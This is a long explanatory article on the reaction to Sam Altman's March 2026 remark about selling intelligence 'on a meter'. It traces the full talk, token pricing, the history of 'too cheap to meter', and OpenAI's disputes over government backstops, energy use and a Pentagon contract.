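# The backlash to Sam Altman's March 2026 remark about selling intelligence on a meter

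## What Altman said at the BlackRock summit on 11 March 2026

Sam Altman runs OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. On 11 March 2026, he told an infrastructure conference in Washington that intelligence would become a utility like electricity or water, which people would buy "from us on a meter". A short video of the remark spread on X from the next day, and news sites and users read it as a plan to put thinking behind a paywall.

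The remark was part of a longer answer about why OpenAI spends so much on data centers, which house the specialised chips that run AI models. Altman was speaking in a friendly setting, to an interviewer who sits on OpenAI's board. At least one news report later reversed the order of his answer.

### The room and the interviewer

The asset manager BlackRock hosted the event, the US Infrastructure Summit, with its subsidiary Global Infrastructure Partners (GIP) and in partnership with the news outlet Semafor. A month earlier, Witkowski (2026), in *CEOs, lawmakers look to tackle infrastructure 'bottlenecks'*, reported that BlackRock was holding the summit because it regarded the capital and labor needed for the data center boom as one of the country's "most stubborn bottlenecks". BlackRock's *2026 Infrastructure Summit* says American infrastructure needs roughly $10 trillion in total investment.

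The summit was invitation-only. BlackRock's published speaker list included the US secretaries of energy, transportation and the interior, senators from both parties, the heads of the power company NextEra and the oil company Chevron, and the presidents of the Teamsters and of the building trades unions. These are people who finance, permit and build power plants. They see a meter as the ordinary way for a capital-heavy business to recover its investment, so a speaker could mention one there without expecting a bad reaction.

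Adebayo "Bayo" Ogunlesi, who interviewed Altman, sits on the boards of both BlackRock and OpenAI. He is a founding partner, chairman and chief executive of GIP, which, according to BlackRock's press release for the summit, owns and operates energy, transport, water and digital infrastructure. BlackRock completed its purchase of GIP in October 2024 and announced the following month that Ogunlesi had joined its board as a non-independent director (BlackRock, 2024). He joined the board of OpenAI, which wanted experience in corporate finance and infrastructure investment, in January 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). His biography on BlackRock's website lists both directorships.

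On stage, Ogunlesi used "we" for both companies. He asked about "the artificial intelligence that we are developing at OpenAI", and about fifteen minutes later said of a training scheme for construction workers that "we at BlackRock share that view". His OpenAI board seat was public, and Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* mentioned it in its report on the talk. The two companies' interests have since moved closer together. In October 2026, *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was asking BlackRock and a group of funds from the United Arab Emirates to anchor a $30 billion investment round at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. OpenAI and BlackRock declined to comment, and the terms could still change.

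### The passage in order

The fullest public record is Rev's transcript, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*. It begins partway through the conversation, and the times below run from that point. Some of what came earlier is in a Fortune article published the next day, *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (Lichtenberg, 2026). According to the article, Altman said that AI had become a "major economic utility" in the preceding months (meaning that it had become useful), and that by late 2028 there might be more thinking capacity inside data centers than outside them.

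About two minutes into the transcript, Ogunlesi brought up the $110 billion funding round that OpenAI had just announced with Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank. He put it at four times the size of the largest public share offering ever. Somebody had asked him what the company was spending it all on.

Altman's answer, starting at 3:12, was infrastructure. He said a company like OpenAI needs a great deal of expensive infrastructure and has to commit to it far in advance. That was why OpenAI did things that "look weird", such as spending heavily before the revenue arrives, or selling advertising, which did not look like its most profitable option. He said all this came from a "fundamental belief in abundance of intelligence". OpenAI wanted to make intelligence "too cheap to meter", a phrase he credited to the energy industry, where he said it "didn't quite work". At 4:22 he said, "We want to flood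 the world with intelligence." The next generation would not even think about it, he said, and everybody would have access to as many geniuses as they needed. To get there, OpenAI had to stop being "capacity constrained".

Ogunlesi asked whether that meant compute, the processing capacity needed to train and run AI models, which it did. He then recalled hearing Altman say many times that compute is revenue, and asked him to explain. Altman was therefore answering a question about how OpenAI earns money from compute when he made the remark about selling intelligence on a meter.

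Altman answered at 5:14 that the business of OpenAI, and of "every other model provider", would look like selling tokens, the small units of text that a language model reads and writes. He said tokens would cost more from a bigger model or one that reasons for longer. A model could work in the background all day, or only on request for customers who "want to pay less", and someday a customer might spend billions of dollars on a single valuable problem. At 5:46, he said OpenAI sees a future "where intelligence is a utility like electricity or water", which customers would buy "from us on a meter" and put to any purpose they liked.

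Altman immediately turned to what would happen if there were not enough intelligence to sell, and Ogunlesi moved the conversation to Stargate, OpenAI's data center program. That change of subject came less than three and a half minutes after the start of the answer about abundance.

Ogunlesi did not ask what Altman meant by a utility. The word usually means a supplier of an essential service such as power or water, which a public body usually regulates and which often has to serve everyone in its area. Altman applied the comparison only to how customers pay and did not mention price control or a duty to serve. It is also unclear whom he meant by "us". He began the same answer by talking about all model providers, so the word may cover the whole industry, though most people who heard the sentence by itself took it to mean OpenAI.

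### What the meter measures

Software developers who connected their programs to OpenAI's models already paid by the token. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that a token is about four characters of English, or three-quarters of a word. Developers pay for the tokens that go in (the question and any documents sent with it) and the tokens that come out. While working towards an answer, reasoning models also produce tokens that the customer never sees. OpenAI charges for those at the output rate, so a one-line reply can cost more than its length suggests.

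OpenAI's newest model at the time of the talk was GPT-5.4. The company's *GPT-5.4* page lists prices of $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and Willison (2026) listed the same prices in *GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano* six days after the summit. At those rates, a 750-word question with a 750-word answer costs a little under two cents. If the model first uses 5,000 hidden tokens for reasoning, the total rises to about nine cents. The smallest model in the family, without the reasoning, would cost about a seventh of a cent for the same exchange. Altman was describing these price differences when he talked about bigger and smaller models and more and less reasoning.

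The meter measures inference, which is running a finished model to answer a request. Training, which produces the model, is a separate and enormous expense that comes before any sale. Ogunlesi asked Altman to explain the difference, since not everybody in the audience would know it. Altman compared training to the 22 years a person spends growing up and getting an education, and inference to the second in which that person then solves a physics problem. He said OpenAI was designing its own chip for inference only, aiming to make it the cheapest to run rather than the fastest. That choice makes sense for a company that expects to make its money by selling tokens in bulk.

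In March 2026, most ChatGPT users paid a flat monthly subscription or used the free tier, which had usage limits, rather than paying for the amount they used. Altman did not mention either option in the passage or say that OpenAI would end them. But he was talking about the future and referred to "people", not developers, so someone who paid nothing for ChatGPT could reasonably wonder whether they would be charged by usage too.

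### The argument from scarcity

The lines after the meter remark contain Altman's reason for building so much. On stage they took three sentences. Laid out, the argument goes like this:

1. Demand for AI is climbing steeply and will keep climbing.
2. The supply of compute is limited, and new capacity takes long commitments.
3. If demand outruns supply, one of three things follows. OpenAI has nothing left to sell to some customers; or the price "gets really high" and access "kind of goes to rich people"; or society decides centrally which uses get the limited supply.
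4. Central planning decisions of that sort "almost always go badly". (Altman did not spell out what is wrong with the rich getting everything, and presumably thought it obvious.)
5. So the best course is to "flood the market".

On this reading, Altman is warning that intelligence will be for the rich if nobody builds enough data centers. Many critics thought he was announcing that outcome.

The argument is also a sales pitch. Of the outcomes in its third step, the first, unsold demand, is a problem for OpenAI, while the second and third are problems for everyone else. Altman lists them together, as though the company's interest and the public's were the same. His remedy for all of them is more of what OpenAI needs, and he proposed it to a room full of people who could help pay for it. The argument could still be right, but it assumes, without saying so, that extra supply would lower prices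 for buyers. That would require sellers to compete, or a seller to choose not to keep the price up, and Altman gave no reason to expect either.

Altman had made a version of this argument in a September 2025 blog post tied to a planned $100 billion investment by Nvidia. In the post, which The Decoder quotes in *Sam Altman says scaling up compute is the literal key*, he imagined that ten gigawatts of compute might find a cure for cancer or else tutor every student on earth. With too little compute, people would have to pick one, and he wrote that "no one wants to make that choice, so let's go build". The post was about rationing compute between good causes. In March, he added prices and rich people to the argument, which strengthened its point about access but made it riskier to quote in part.

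### What dropped out

The clip of the meter remark left out most of the talk around it, including the goal of abundance, which Altman had set out first, and the scarcity argument, which came directly after the remark.

Some written reports shortened the sentence. Gizmodo ended the quotation at "on a meter", omitting the clause about people using intelligence for whatever they want. That clause is hardly a promise, but it changes the picture a little by making the customer like someone who buys power and plugs in any appliance they like, whereas the shortened sentence is only about paying. The Blaze's *Sam Altman tells BlackRock he wants AI on a meter* printed the clause, and its subheading also kept the condition in the scarcity argument, that only the rich would have access *if* there was not enough to go around. Its framing was hardly friendlier to Altman, so a hostile reading did not depend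 on cutting the quotation short.

Gizmodo also changed the order of Altman's remarks. It quoted the meter sentence first and then wrote that Altman "expanded on this idea" with the lines about abundance and "too cheap to meter". In the talk, he said those lines about two minutes earlier, in reply to a different question. Gizmodo's order makes abundance look like something Altman added to soften the meter remark, but on stage he stated abundance as the principle and used the meter to describe how the business works. The difference is modest, because the article includes both statements in Altman's own words and explains that a shortage of compute would push companies to charge more or turn customers away.

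Lichtenberg reported the abundance goal and the comparison with water and electricity together on 12 March, but the headline was about Altman's admission that AI upsets the balance of power between labor and capital. For its own account of the day, BlackRock chose Altman's line about infrastructure being so expensive.

### "Too cheap to meter", on a meter

In the full passage, Altman said within two and a half minutes that OpenAI wants intelligence to be too cheap to meter and that people will buy it on a meter. These statements seem to conflict, which is not apparent from the clip alone.

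In *Too Cheap to Meter*, US Nuclear Regulatory Commission historian Thomas Wellock traces the phrase "too cheap to meter" to a speech that Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, gave to science writers in 1954. Strauss predicted that "our children will enjoy in their homes electrical energy too cheap to meter", along with an end to great famines and much longer lives. Defenders of nuclear power have since argued that Strauss was secretly thinking of fusion, then a classified program, and not of the fission reactors the industry later built. Wellock found no evidence for this in Strauss's papers. Strauss talked about fission in the speech and, a few days later, repeated the prediction in answer to a radio question about "commercial power from atomic piles". He was far more cautious about fusion when that program became public in 1955.

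The power companies hated the slogan. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called it "a myth", because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill, so even very cheap fuel would not have reduced the bill much. The trade magazine *Electrical World* called it a "delusion" and said utilities would welcome many more customers, "with a meter in each and every one".

Altman knew that the phrase had aged badly and said in an aside that it "didn't quite work", but he had used it more confidently the year before. In *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay of 10 June, Altman (2025) described a near future of abundant intelligence and energy. TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* quotes the essay's claim that intelligence too cheap to meter is "well within grasp". Six weeks later, Altman told a Federal Reserve conference that it looked as if "we're about to deliver on" it, as Lichtenberg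 (2025) reported in *'Intelligence too cheap to meter' is AI's next frontier, Sam Altman says*. His evidence was that the cost of each unit of intelligence had fallen more than tenfold every year for five years. In March 2026 he again described intelligence too cheap to meter as an aim, no longer as something about to be delivered.

Taken literally, the two statements conflict. By "too cheap to meter", Strauss meant that measuring each customer's use would be more trouble than it was worth, so the supplier would charge a flat fee or nothing. On the radio, he gave water as the example of something already too cheap to be metered. Altman, 72 years later, named water as something people buy by the meter.

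Taken loosely, they are compatible, because a supplier can meter usage even when the price per unit is tiny. Most people in rich countries switch on a lamp without thinking about the cost, even though their electricity is metered. Altman's wish for a generation that "doesn't think about" intelligence describes that kind of cheapness. The loose reading also agrees with the 2025 essay, in which Altman expects the cost of intelligence to fall close to the cost of electricity. Companies sell electricity by the kilowatt-hour, so even on Altman's forecast intelligence would be metered. And no supplier could offer unmetered access to the kind of work Altman had just described, with billions of dollars going into one problem.

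Altman probably had the loose reading in mind, which is a much smaller promise than the slogan. Under that reading, the price per token will fall, as Altman claimed it had already done about a thousandfold for a hard question since OpenAI's first reasoning model. The promise doesn't cover the size of anyone's bill, which depends on how many tokens they come to need, or who sets the rate. People who disliked the sentence because it had OpenAI charging for something as basic as intelligence would have found the same arrangement in the full transcript.

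### The mood Altman described

About 22 minutes into the talk, Altman said AI would reshape society so much that the few companies developing it should not make the decisions about it, and that people should set the rules through the democratic process. This seems to conflict with Altman's earlier remark that central planning of scarce compute almost always goes badly. The two views are compatible if voters limit how people may use AI while the market decides who gets how much of it, but Altman did not make that distinction.

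Ogunlesi then asked where the United States was most vulnerable in the global race. Altman named the supply chain, how quickly American companies, scientists and government adopt AI, and whether the rest of the world would build on American technology. While discussing adoption, about twenty minutes after the meter remark, Altman said that AI "is not very popular in the US right now". He said people blamed data centers for higher electricity prices, and almost every company that laid off staff was blaming AI, "whether or not it really is about AI".

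## The disputes OpenAI was already in: energy, public money and the Pentagon

On stage, Altman blamed AI's unpopularity on power bills and layoffs but did not mention OpenAI's own recent record. In the four months before the summit, the company had argued in public about whether taxpayers should back its spending, how much water and electricity ChatGPT uses, and a Pentagon contract that it amended within days of signing. Some coverage of the clip brought these disputes up again.

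### Friar and the federal backstop

On 5 November 2025, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told a Wall Street Journal interviewer how hard it was to finance chips. According to the transcript in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI Sarah Friar sparks firestorm* (2025), she said the company was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps governments. When the interviewer asked if she meant a federal subsidy, Friar said she meant "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". A backstop is a government promise to cover losses or guarantee loans if a private borrower cannot pay.

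Friar said a guarantee would cut the cost of the financing and raise the "loan to value", the share of a purchase that a company can pay for with debt. It would do both by moving the risk of default from the lender to taxpayers. A bank that lends money for chips charges interest partly to cover the chance that the borrower will default, so it can charge less if the government has promised to pay in that case. On $100 billion of debt, one percentage point off the interest rate saves the borrower $1 billion a year. The bank can also lend more against the same chips, because it needs less of the shareholders' money to absorb losses.

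The interviewer then asked whether Friar meant "some federal backstop for chip investment", and she said, "Exactly." She said no when asked whether anything tangible was in the works with the White House.

Friar corrected herself on LinkedIn the same day. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI walks back statement it wants a government backstop* quotes her as writing that OpenAI was "not seeking a government backstop for our infrastructure commitments" and that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point". She wrote that she had meant that American technological strength needs industrial capacity, which the private sector and government both have to help build.

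That is hard to reconcile with the transcript, in which Friar did more than choose an unlucky word. She explained how a guarantee would affect the terms of a loan, then agreed with the interviewer's blunter version. The transcript does support her claim that OpenAI had no deal in hand. She described help the company would welcome and denied that anyone was arranging it.

### Altman's "insurer of last resort"

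Gizmodo's *Why Is the AI Czar Already Saying OpenAI Won’t Get a Bailout?* reported that on the day of Friar's interview, Altman had appeared on the economist Tyler Cowen's podcast and predicted that the government would end up as "the insurer of last resort". This made things worse because the two remarks together sounded like a joint request for government support.

They were nearly three weeks apart. Cowen had recorded the conversation in front of an audience on 17 October, according to the transcript in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), and his question was different. He pointed out that the federal government insures nuclear power plants because people worry about them even if they are quite safe, and asked whether AI companies would end up in the same position.

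Altman answered that once something gets "sufficiently huge", the government is "kind of the insurer of last resort", whether or not anyone has written that down, "as we've seen in various financial crises". He expected AI's economic impact to be so large that he thought the government would become its insurer of last resort too, though he did not expect officials to write the policies as they do for nuclear plants. Cowen said he feared a government that insures first rather than last, and Altman said he didn't want that either.

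In context, Altman was making a forecast, not asking for money. The forecast is still awkward coming from the head of OpenAI because it raises what economists call moral hazard. A growing business that expects the government to rescue anything big enough has less reason to be careful, even if it never asks for help.

Altman tried to end the argument on 6 November with a long post on X. Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025) quotes the post's central claim, "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centers". CIOL's *Let the market decide* (2025) reproduces passages in which Altman wrote that if OpenAI gets something wrong and cannot fix it, "we should fail", and other companies will carry on. He suggested that governments could build and own computing capacity and keep the benefits for the public. He also said OpenAI had discussed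 loan guarantees for American chip factories, which he considered different from guarantees for a private company's data centers.

In the post, Altman also gave "insurer of last resort" a new meaning, tying it to catastrophes that only a government could deal with, such as an AI-driven cyberattack on a whole country. In October, he had used financial crises and badly run insurance companies as examples and cited the size of AI's economic impact as his reason. The October version was about what happens when something too large to lose gets into trouble, which is much closer to what people were accusing him of wanting.

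David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, replied on X that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He said the administration wanted to make permitting and power generation easier without raising what households pay for electricity.

### What OpenAI had asked Washington for

On 27 October, ten days before Altman's post, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (Lehane, 2025). He asked the office to work with Congress to extend a tax credit for chip factories to grid equipment, AI servers and "AI data centers". He also asked for "grants, cost-sharing agreements, loans, or loan guarantees" to help manufacturers expand, particularly in materials such as copper and electrical steel, where he said China was distorting the market.

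Critics, including the AI commentator Gary Marcus, contrasted the letter with Altman's denial. Altman replied that the proposals were for the whole sector and not for OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI faces questions over calls for government support* (2025). The Decoder countered that guarantees for a whole sector would still move financial risk to the public, and that the dominant company would probably gain most.

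The October letter does not contradict what Altman wrote. He ruled out guarantees for OpenAI's data centers, and Lehane had asked for guarantees for manufacturers and a tax credit for data centers. But the distinction is little comfort to taxpayers, because a tax credit costs them money even when the project succeeds, while a loan guarantee may cost nothing if the borrower repays. The credit is worth 35% of qualifying spending, so a data center with $10 billion of it would earn its owner $3.5 billion.

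On 18 November, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate's banking committee, wrote to Sacks and the office's director, Michael Kratsios, to ask whether they had discussed a backstop with any AI company (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). She suspected OpenAI of entangling itself with the government and the economy so that officials would have no choice but to rescue it. Warren overstated one point when she wrote that OpenAI wanted loan guarantees or grants that could prop up its data center investments. Lehane had proposed them for the companies that make the materials and equipment.

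Warren (2026) wrote to Altman on 28 January 2026, six weeks before the BlackRock summit. Sacks had still not answered her. This letter cited better evidence, OpenAI's March 2025 recommendation of "tax credits, loans, and other vehicles" for companies building AI infrastructure, which comes closer to the kind of help Altman later disowned. Warren also pointed out that his denial covered only OpenAI and left room for guarantees to the whole industry.

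Warren compared OpenAI's commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years with its revenue, which had reached an annualized $20 billion in 2025, and found a gap of up to $300 billion. Her estimate is rough. She credited OpenAI with $100 billion of revenue in 2028 and $200 billion in each of the next five years, for a total of $1.1 trillion, but left out 2026 and 2027, for which the company projected another $90 billion. That omission overstates the gap, but she also understated it by treating all revenue as available for computing, when OpenAI has salaries and other bills to pay. The gap depends on forecasts that nobody could check in January, but her arithmetic shows why people kept asking who would pay if the forecasts were wrong.

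By the summer of 2026, a private company was offering to meet some of the need that Friar had described. In July, the chipmaker Nvidia was negotiating to guarantee $250 billion of financing for a data center project in Ohio that OpenAI wanted to lease, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia in talks with OpenAI to guarantee $322b financing for data centre* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars. The ten-gigawatt project would cost more than $500 billion. A month later, Patrizio's *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (2026) reported that Nvidia had cut its proposed initial commitment to less than $120 billion. Nvidia has a reason to take the risk, since the project would use its chips, and its shareholders would bear any loss rather than taxpayers. Still, the size of the guarantee under discussion suggests that OpenAI's own promise to pay was not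 enough for a project on this scale.

### "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human"

At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, an interviewer asked Altman about ChatGPT's water use. He called the claim that it takes gallons per query "completely untrue, totally insane" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage*). He said the data centers behind ChatGPT had largely stopped using evaporative cooling, which removes heat by evaporating water.

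He was more accommodating about electricity, saying it was "fair" to raise AI's energy needs and that the world had to move quickly to nuclear, wind or solar power. Then he objected to how people compare AI with humans. "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human," he said, and some of the audience laughed. He mentioned twenty years of life and the food a person eats in that time, and the roughly 100 billion people before them who learned to avoid predators and do science.

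The joke has a reasonable point. Training a model takes a great deal of energy before it answers any questions, and so does raising a person. A comparison is unfair if it includes the energy used to train the model but counts only a few moments of thought for the person. Altman proposed comparing the energy each uses to answer a question after training. On that basis, he said, AI had "probably" caught up with people already.

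Altman's figure for the energy used by an answer came from *The Gentle Singularity*, his June 2025 essay, which also described intelligence too cheap to meter. He put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, about what an oven uses in a second. An adult's body runs on roughly 100 watts, so it uses that much energy in about twelve seconds. The brain alone, at around 20 watts, takes about a minute. If Altman's figure is right, ChatGPT uses much less energy than a person on any question that would take the person five minutes.

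Altman's average from mid-2025 is a poor guide to how much energy someone used in February 2026. He published it before OpenAI released GPT-5 and its successors, and Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that energy use varies with the task, for example between making an image and answering a question. A model that reasons at length before replying also produces many more tokens than one that answers straight away.

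An average per query is also a poor guide to total electricity use. Lehane's letter gave OpenAI's building target as ten gigawatts. At full load, that capacity would use enough electricity in a day for about 700 billion queries at 0.34 watt-hours each, or more than 80 for every person on earth. OpenAI presumably doesn't expect that many. Some of the capacity will go to training, and some to work that takes far more energy than a short chat, such as the models running in the background all day that Altman described to BlackRock's guests. People who worry about the grid have the full ten gigawatts in mind, so a low average per query doesn't address their concern.

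The human comparison also has problems. A person eats whether or not anyone asks them a question, so asking ChatGPT instead saves none of that energy and adds the data center's demand. If Altman's appeal to evolution means counting the energy used by 100 billion ancestors toward a human mind, the same energy should count toward ChatGPT, because OpenAI trained it on what their descendants wrote. Many people will also dislike hearing childhood described as an input to production, since parents don't feed a child for twenty years in order to get answers out of it.

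Altman returned to the comparison at the BlackRock summit about three weeks later, citing 22 years of growing up and education. It illustrates the difference between training and inference well, but it meant that he treated a human upbringing as equivalent to a training run in the same talk where he proposed selling intelligence by the unit.

Altman was probably right about the water claim he was asked about, but he dropped the subject too soon. A January 2026 report by the water technology company Xylem and the research firm Global Water Intelligence, cited by Quiroz-Gutierrez, found that 56% of data centers worldwide still use some form of evaporative cooling. OpenAI's complex in Abilene, Texas, will reportedly recirculate its cooling water in a closed loop, after an initial fill of eight million gallons from the city.

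Cooling is also only part of the water use, since power stations need water to generate a data center's electricity and chip factories need it for manufacturing. Xylem and Global Water Intelligence expect the water used in making the chips to rise from about 4.1 trillion liters a year to 29.3 trillion by 2050. They expect the water used in generating data centers' power to grow by only about 18%, to 22.3 trillion liters a year. Xylem sells water equipment and stands to gain from alarm about shortages, and any forecast to 2050 is uncertain, but changing the cooling system still wouldn't settle the matter.

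### Who pays for the electricity

For most Americans, the main energy question is how data centers affect their monthly bill. A new data center can raise or lower it. Much of the cost of a grid is fixed, because the utility has to pay for its power lines and plants however much electricity it sells. If a data center moves in where there is spare capacity, it takes on part of those costs and everyone else can pay a little less. If the utility has to build new plants and lines for it, and regulators spread the expense over all customers, households pay more. Data centers can also raise bills without any construction, by bidding for a limited supply of power and driving up its price.

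Lehane wrote that OpenAI aimed to be a "net contributor" to the regions where it builds, "helping keep energy reliable and affordable for everyone". He said the company was adding its own gas and solar generation at some sites and working with local utilities at others. He said it had also designed its data centers to use less power when grid demand peaks, which is when power is most expensive and utilities are closest to needing another plant.

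These are sensible measures, and the last one could make a real difference, because a grid has to be large enough for its busiest hours. But Lehane stated affordability only as a goal and did not offer to cover any increase in neighbors' bills.

In the same letter, Lehane warned that limits on electricity generation threatened America's lead in AI. He noted that the United States had added 51 gigawatts of capacity in 2024 while China added 429, and called for the United States to add 100 gigawatts a year. He wrote that buyers often wait more than two years for critical equipment. A large new customer is most likely to raise prices for the rest when power and equipment are scarce. Building as much as Lehane wanted should ease the pressure, but data centers can go up faster than transmission lines, including one in the Midwest that he cited as taking thirteen years.

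So there was some truth to the complaint Altman reported at the BlackRock summit, that data centers make electricity more expensive. How true it is in a given town depends on how much spare capacity the local grid has and how the regulator divides the costs. The complaint also made his comparison unfortunate, because he told people that intelligence would work like electricity when, by his own account, they were angry about electricity prices.

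### The Pentagon contract

The third dispute was less than two weeks old when Altman spoke. On 27 February 2026, OpenAI agreed to let the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, use its models on classified networks. Hours earlier, OpenAI's rival Anthropic had turned down a similar agreement, and the administration had said it would label Anthropic a "supply-chain risk".

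Anthropic had wanted the contract to rule out two uses explicitly: mass surveillance of Americans, and weapons that decide to strike without human oversight. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*, reported that Altman had spoken up for that position earlier in the same week. Many OpenAI employees had also signed an open letter backing Anthropic before OpenAI took the contract.

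The argument over the terms was mainly about a clause that lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes", which appears in the extract published in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Most of the limits that follow refer back to existing rules. For example, the system will not direct autonomous weapons if a law, a regulation or the department's own policy says a human must be in control, but this limit doesn't apply where no such rule exists. Leo Gao, who works on AI alignment at OpenAI, called the additions "window dressing".

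The first of OpenAI's two defenses was that the contract names the laws and policies as they stand today, so the limits would survive if the government later loosened them. Katrina Mulligan, the company's head of national security partnerships, argued this in a question-and-answer session on X. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, thought the text seemed to hold the department to current interpretations of surveillance law. On weapons, though, he pointed out that the department can change its own policies whenever it wants, and that nothing in the published language obliges it to keep the present ones. He also said nobody could judge the limits properly without the whole contract, which OpenAI says it may not publish because the system is classified.

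The second defense was technical. OpenAI would run the models in the cloud under its own safety systems, which could refuse requests that crossed its red lines, and its security-cleared staff would stay involved. Mulligan argued that this protects people better than a usage policy, which is "not a guarantee of anything". OpenAI also argued that its models could not power fully autonomous weapons, because these would need a model on the device itself. That argument is persuasive for a drone that has to make decisions out of radio contact, but less so for one that stays connected and receives its targets from a server.

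The department had accepted these protections from OpenAI after punishing Anthropic for asking for limits, which was odd if the protections were as strong as OpenAI claimed. The Decoder wrote that everyone was trying to explain this. OpenAI wrote that it did not know why Anthropic could not reach the same deal. Kahn's account suggests that the department may have accepted OpenAI's limits because they were set through references to existing law and through the technology, while it objected to a supplier's contract restricting what it could do.

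### The amendments

On the Saturday night, Altman conceded on X that the deal "was definitely rushed, and the optics don't look good". He said he had wanted to calm the fight between the Pentagon and the AI industry, and he called the action against Anthropic a very bad decision. He was surprised that so many critics seemed to trust technology executives over elected officials, and said he was terrified of AI companies that "act like they have more power than the government". He also said it might have been better for a government project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), though he thought this unlikely.

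By Monday 2 March, OpenAI had agreed new language with the department. It bars the department from intentionally using the system for domestic spying on Americans, including with personal data the government buys from companies, such as phone location records. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services.

In a memo to staff that he also posted on X, Altman wrote that the company "shouldn't have rushed" and that the deal "just looked opportunistic and sloppy". Many outlets put the admission in their headlines, including Bloomberg in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Says Pentagon Deal Looked ‘Sloppy’* (2026). Altman apologized for the deal's haste and appearance, and presented the new text as making existing principles "very clear".

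The amendments went further and barred the department from using OpenAI's system to track Americans with commercially available data. Two days earlier, Mulligan had written that OpenAI "can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available datasets". *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) cites reporting in The Atlantic that Anthropic had sought similar guarantees and that the disagreement was a major reason its talks collapsed. Bullock said the new wording significantly improved the surveillance terms but did nothing about autonomous weapons. The ban on "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking may still not cover a program that picks up Americans' data while looking for foreigners.

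Nolan also reports that Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist at OpenAI, wrote publicly that he did not think "this deal was worth it". People had chalked criticism on the sidewalk outside the company's San Francisco offices.

### The boycott

Some users went further and urged others to drop ChatGPT for Claude. The market research firm Sensor Tower reported that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from one day to the next, which became the most quoted measure of the campaign. One-star reviews also rose.

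The 295% figure measures the rise in daily uninstalls, not the share of users who left. If 10,000 people delete the app on an ordinary day, a 295% rise means that 39,500 did so on this one, almost four times as many. (TechRadar's *'It just looked opportunistic and sloppy'* (2026) put it at "nearly three times".) ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users worldwide in October 2025, so even a jump that large could involve a small fraction of them. The percentage alone does not show how many people left or how many later came back.

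Claude's gains should be interpreted with similar care. Sensor Tower recorded a 37% rise in Claude's US installs on the Friday and 51% on the Saturday, and the app reached the top of Apple's App Store chart for the first time. The chart ranks free apps by downloads, so an app that hundreds of millions of people already have can lose first place to a much smaller rival for a week without losing many users. Users also had grievances unrelated to the Pentagon. TechRadar found Reddit users complaining that ChatGPT's answers had got worse, and OpenAI had recently angered others by retiring an older model, GPT-4o.

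## The first reactions, 12 to 23 March 2026

The reaction began on X on 12 March, the day after the talk, when an account called Chief Nerd posted the clip. The caption included a siren emoji, Altman's name in capitals and the remark up to "on a meter", but left out the clause about people using intelligence for whatever they want. Angry responses appeared the same day. By the end of 13 March, one website had asked readers to picture a person who can't pay an intelligence bill, and another had accused Altman of putting intelligence behind a paywall.

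### Two articles on 12 March

Lichtenberg's article for Fortune went online at 10:16 that morning, Eastern time, and led with Altman's comments on jobs. Altman had said that capitalism depends on something like a balance of power between labor and capital, and that this changes "if it's hard in many of our current jobs to outwork a GPU" (the kind of chip that runs AI models). He did not think anyone knew what to do about it. Lichtenberg also reported that Altman had met entrepreneurs in India who were trying to build "zero person" startups, in which AI would write the software and handle legal work and customer support. Altman predicted that the leaders of companies and countries would become unable to do their jobs without AI, and that gross domestic product might plummet in a "forever deflationary world".

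Lichtenberg gave the idea of intelligence as a utility one sentence, near the end. He did not quote the meter remark, though he did quote "too cheap to meter" and the line about flooding the world with intelligence.

Most of what he chose is at least as alarming as the meter remark. Losing the power to bargain over pay is a bigger problem for a worker than the price of a token. But the meter remark is easier to understand, because everyone already knows what a utility bill is, while explaining why a shift between labor and capital matters takes a paragraph. The remark also has an identifiable seller, "us", so people have someone to be angry with. It was probably better material for a short video, whatever its importance in the talk.

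Gizmodo published its article at 4:55 that afternoon, about six and a half hours after Fortune. The writer, AJ Dellinger, focused on the meter remark, and the headline called Altman "Just the Man to Collect the Bills". Dellinger described the talk as a "surprisingly clear articulation" of how Altman imagines the future, but wasn't sure Altman had meant it the way it sounded. To him, it brought up "the nightmarish image of someone being unable to pay their intelligence bill".

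Altman had been explaining how a business like his earns money. With that image, Dellinger asked his readers to think about a customer who runs out of money and is cut off, as happens when a power bill goes unpaid. On stage, Altman had mentioned people who cannot pay only to say that a shortage of compute would make the problem worse. Dellinger did not mention that ChatGPT had a free tier.

He also objected to the phrase "too cheap to meter", which he thought sounded more like "you get what you pay for" when applied to intelligence. A kilowatt-hour does the same work whatever it costs, but tokens vary in quality. Altman had said so himself a few sentences before the meter remark, when he described charging more for bigger models and longer reasoning. Cheap intelligence for everyone could therefore mean that everyone gets the small model and some people also get the large one.

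Dellinger was working from more of the talk than the clip people on X were reacting to. He quoted the lines about abundance and explained tokens and the shortage of compute, but he still found the remark unpleasant.

### The Poke's "paywall"

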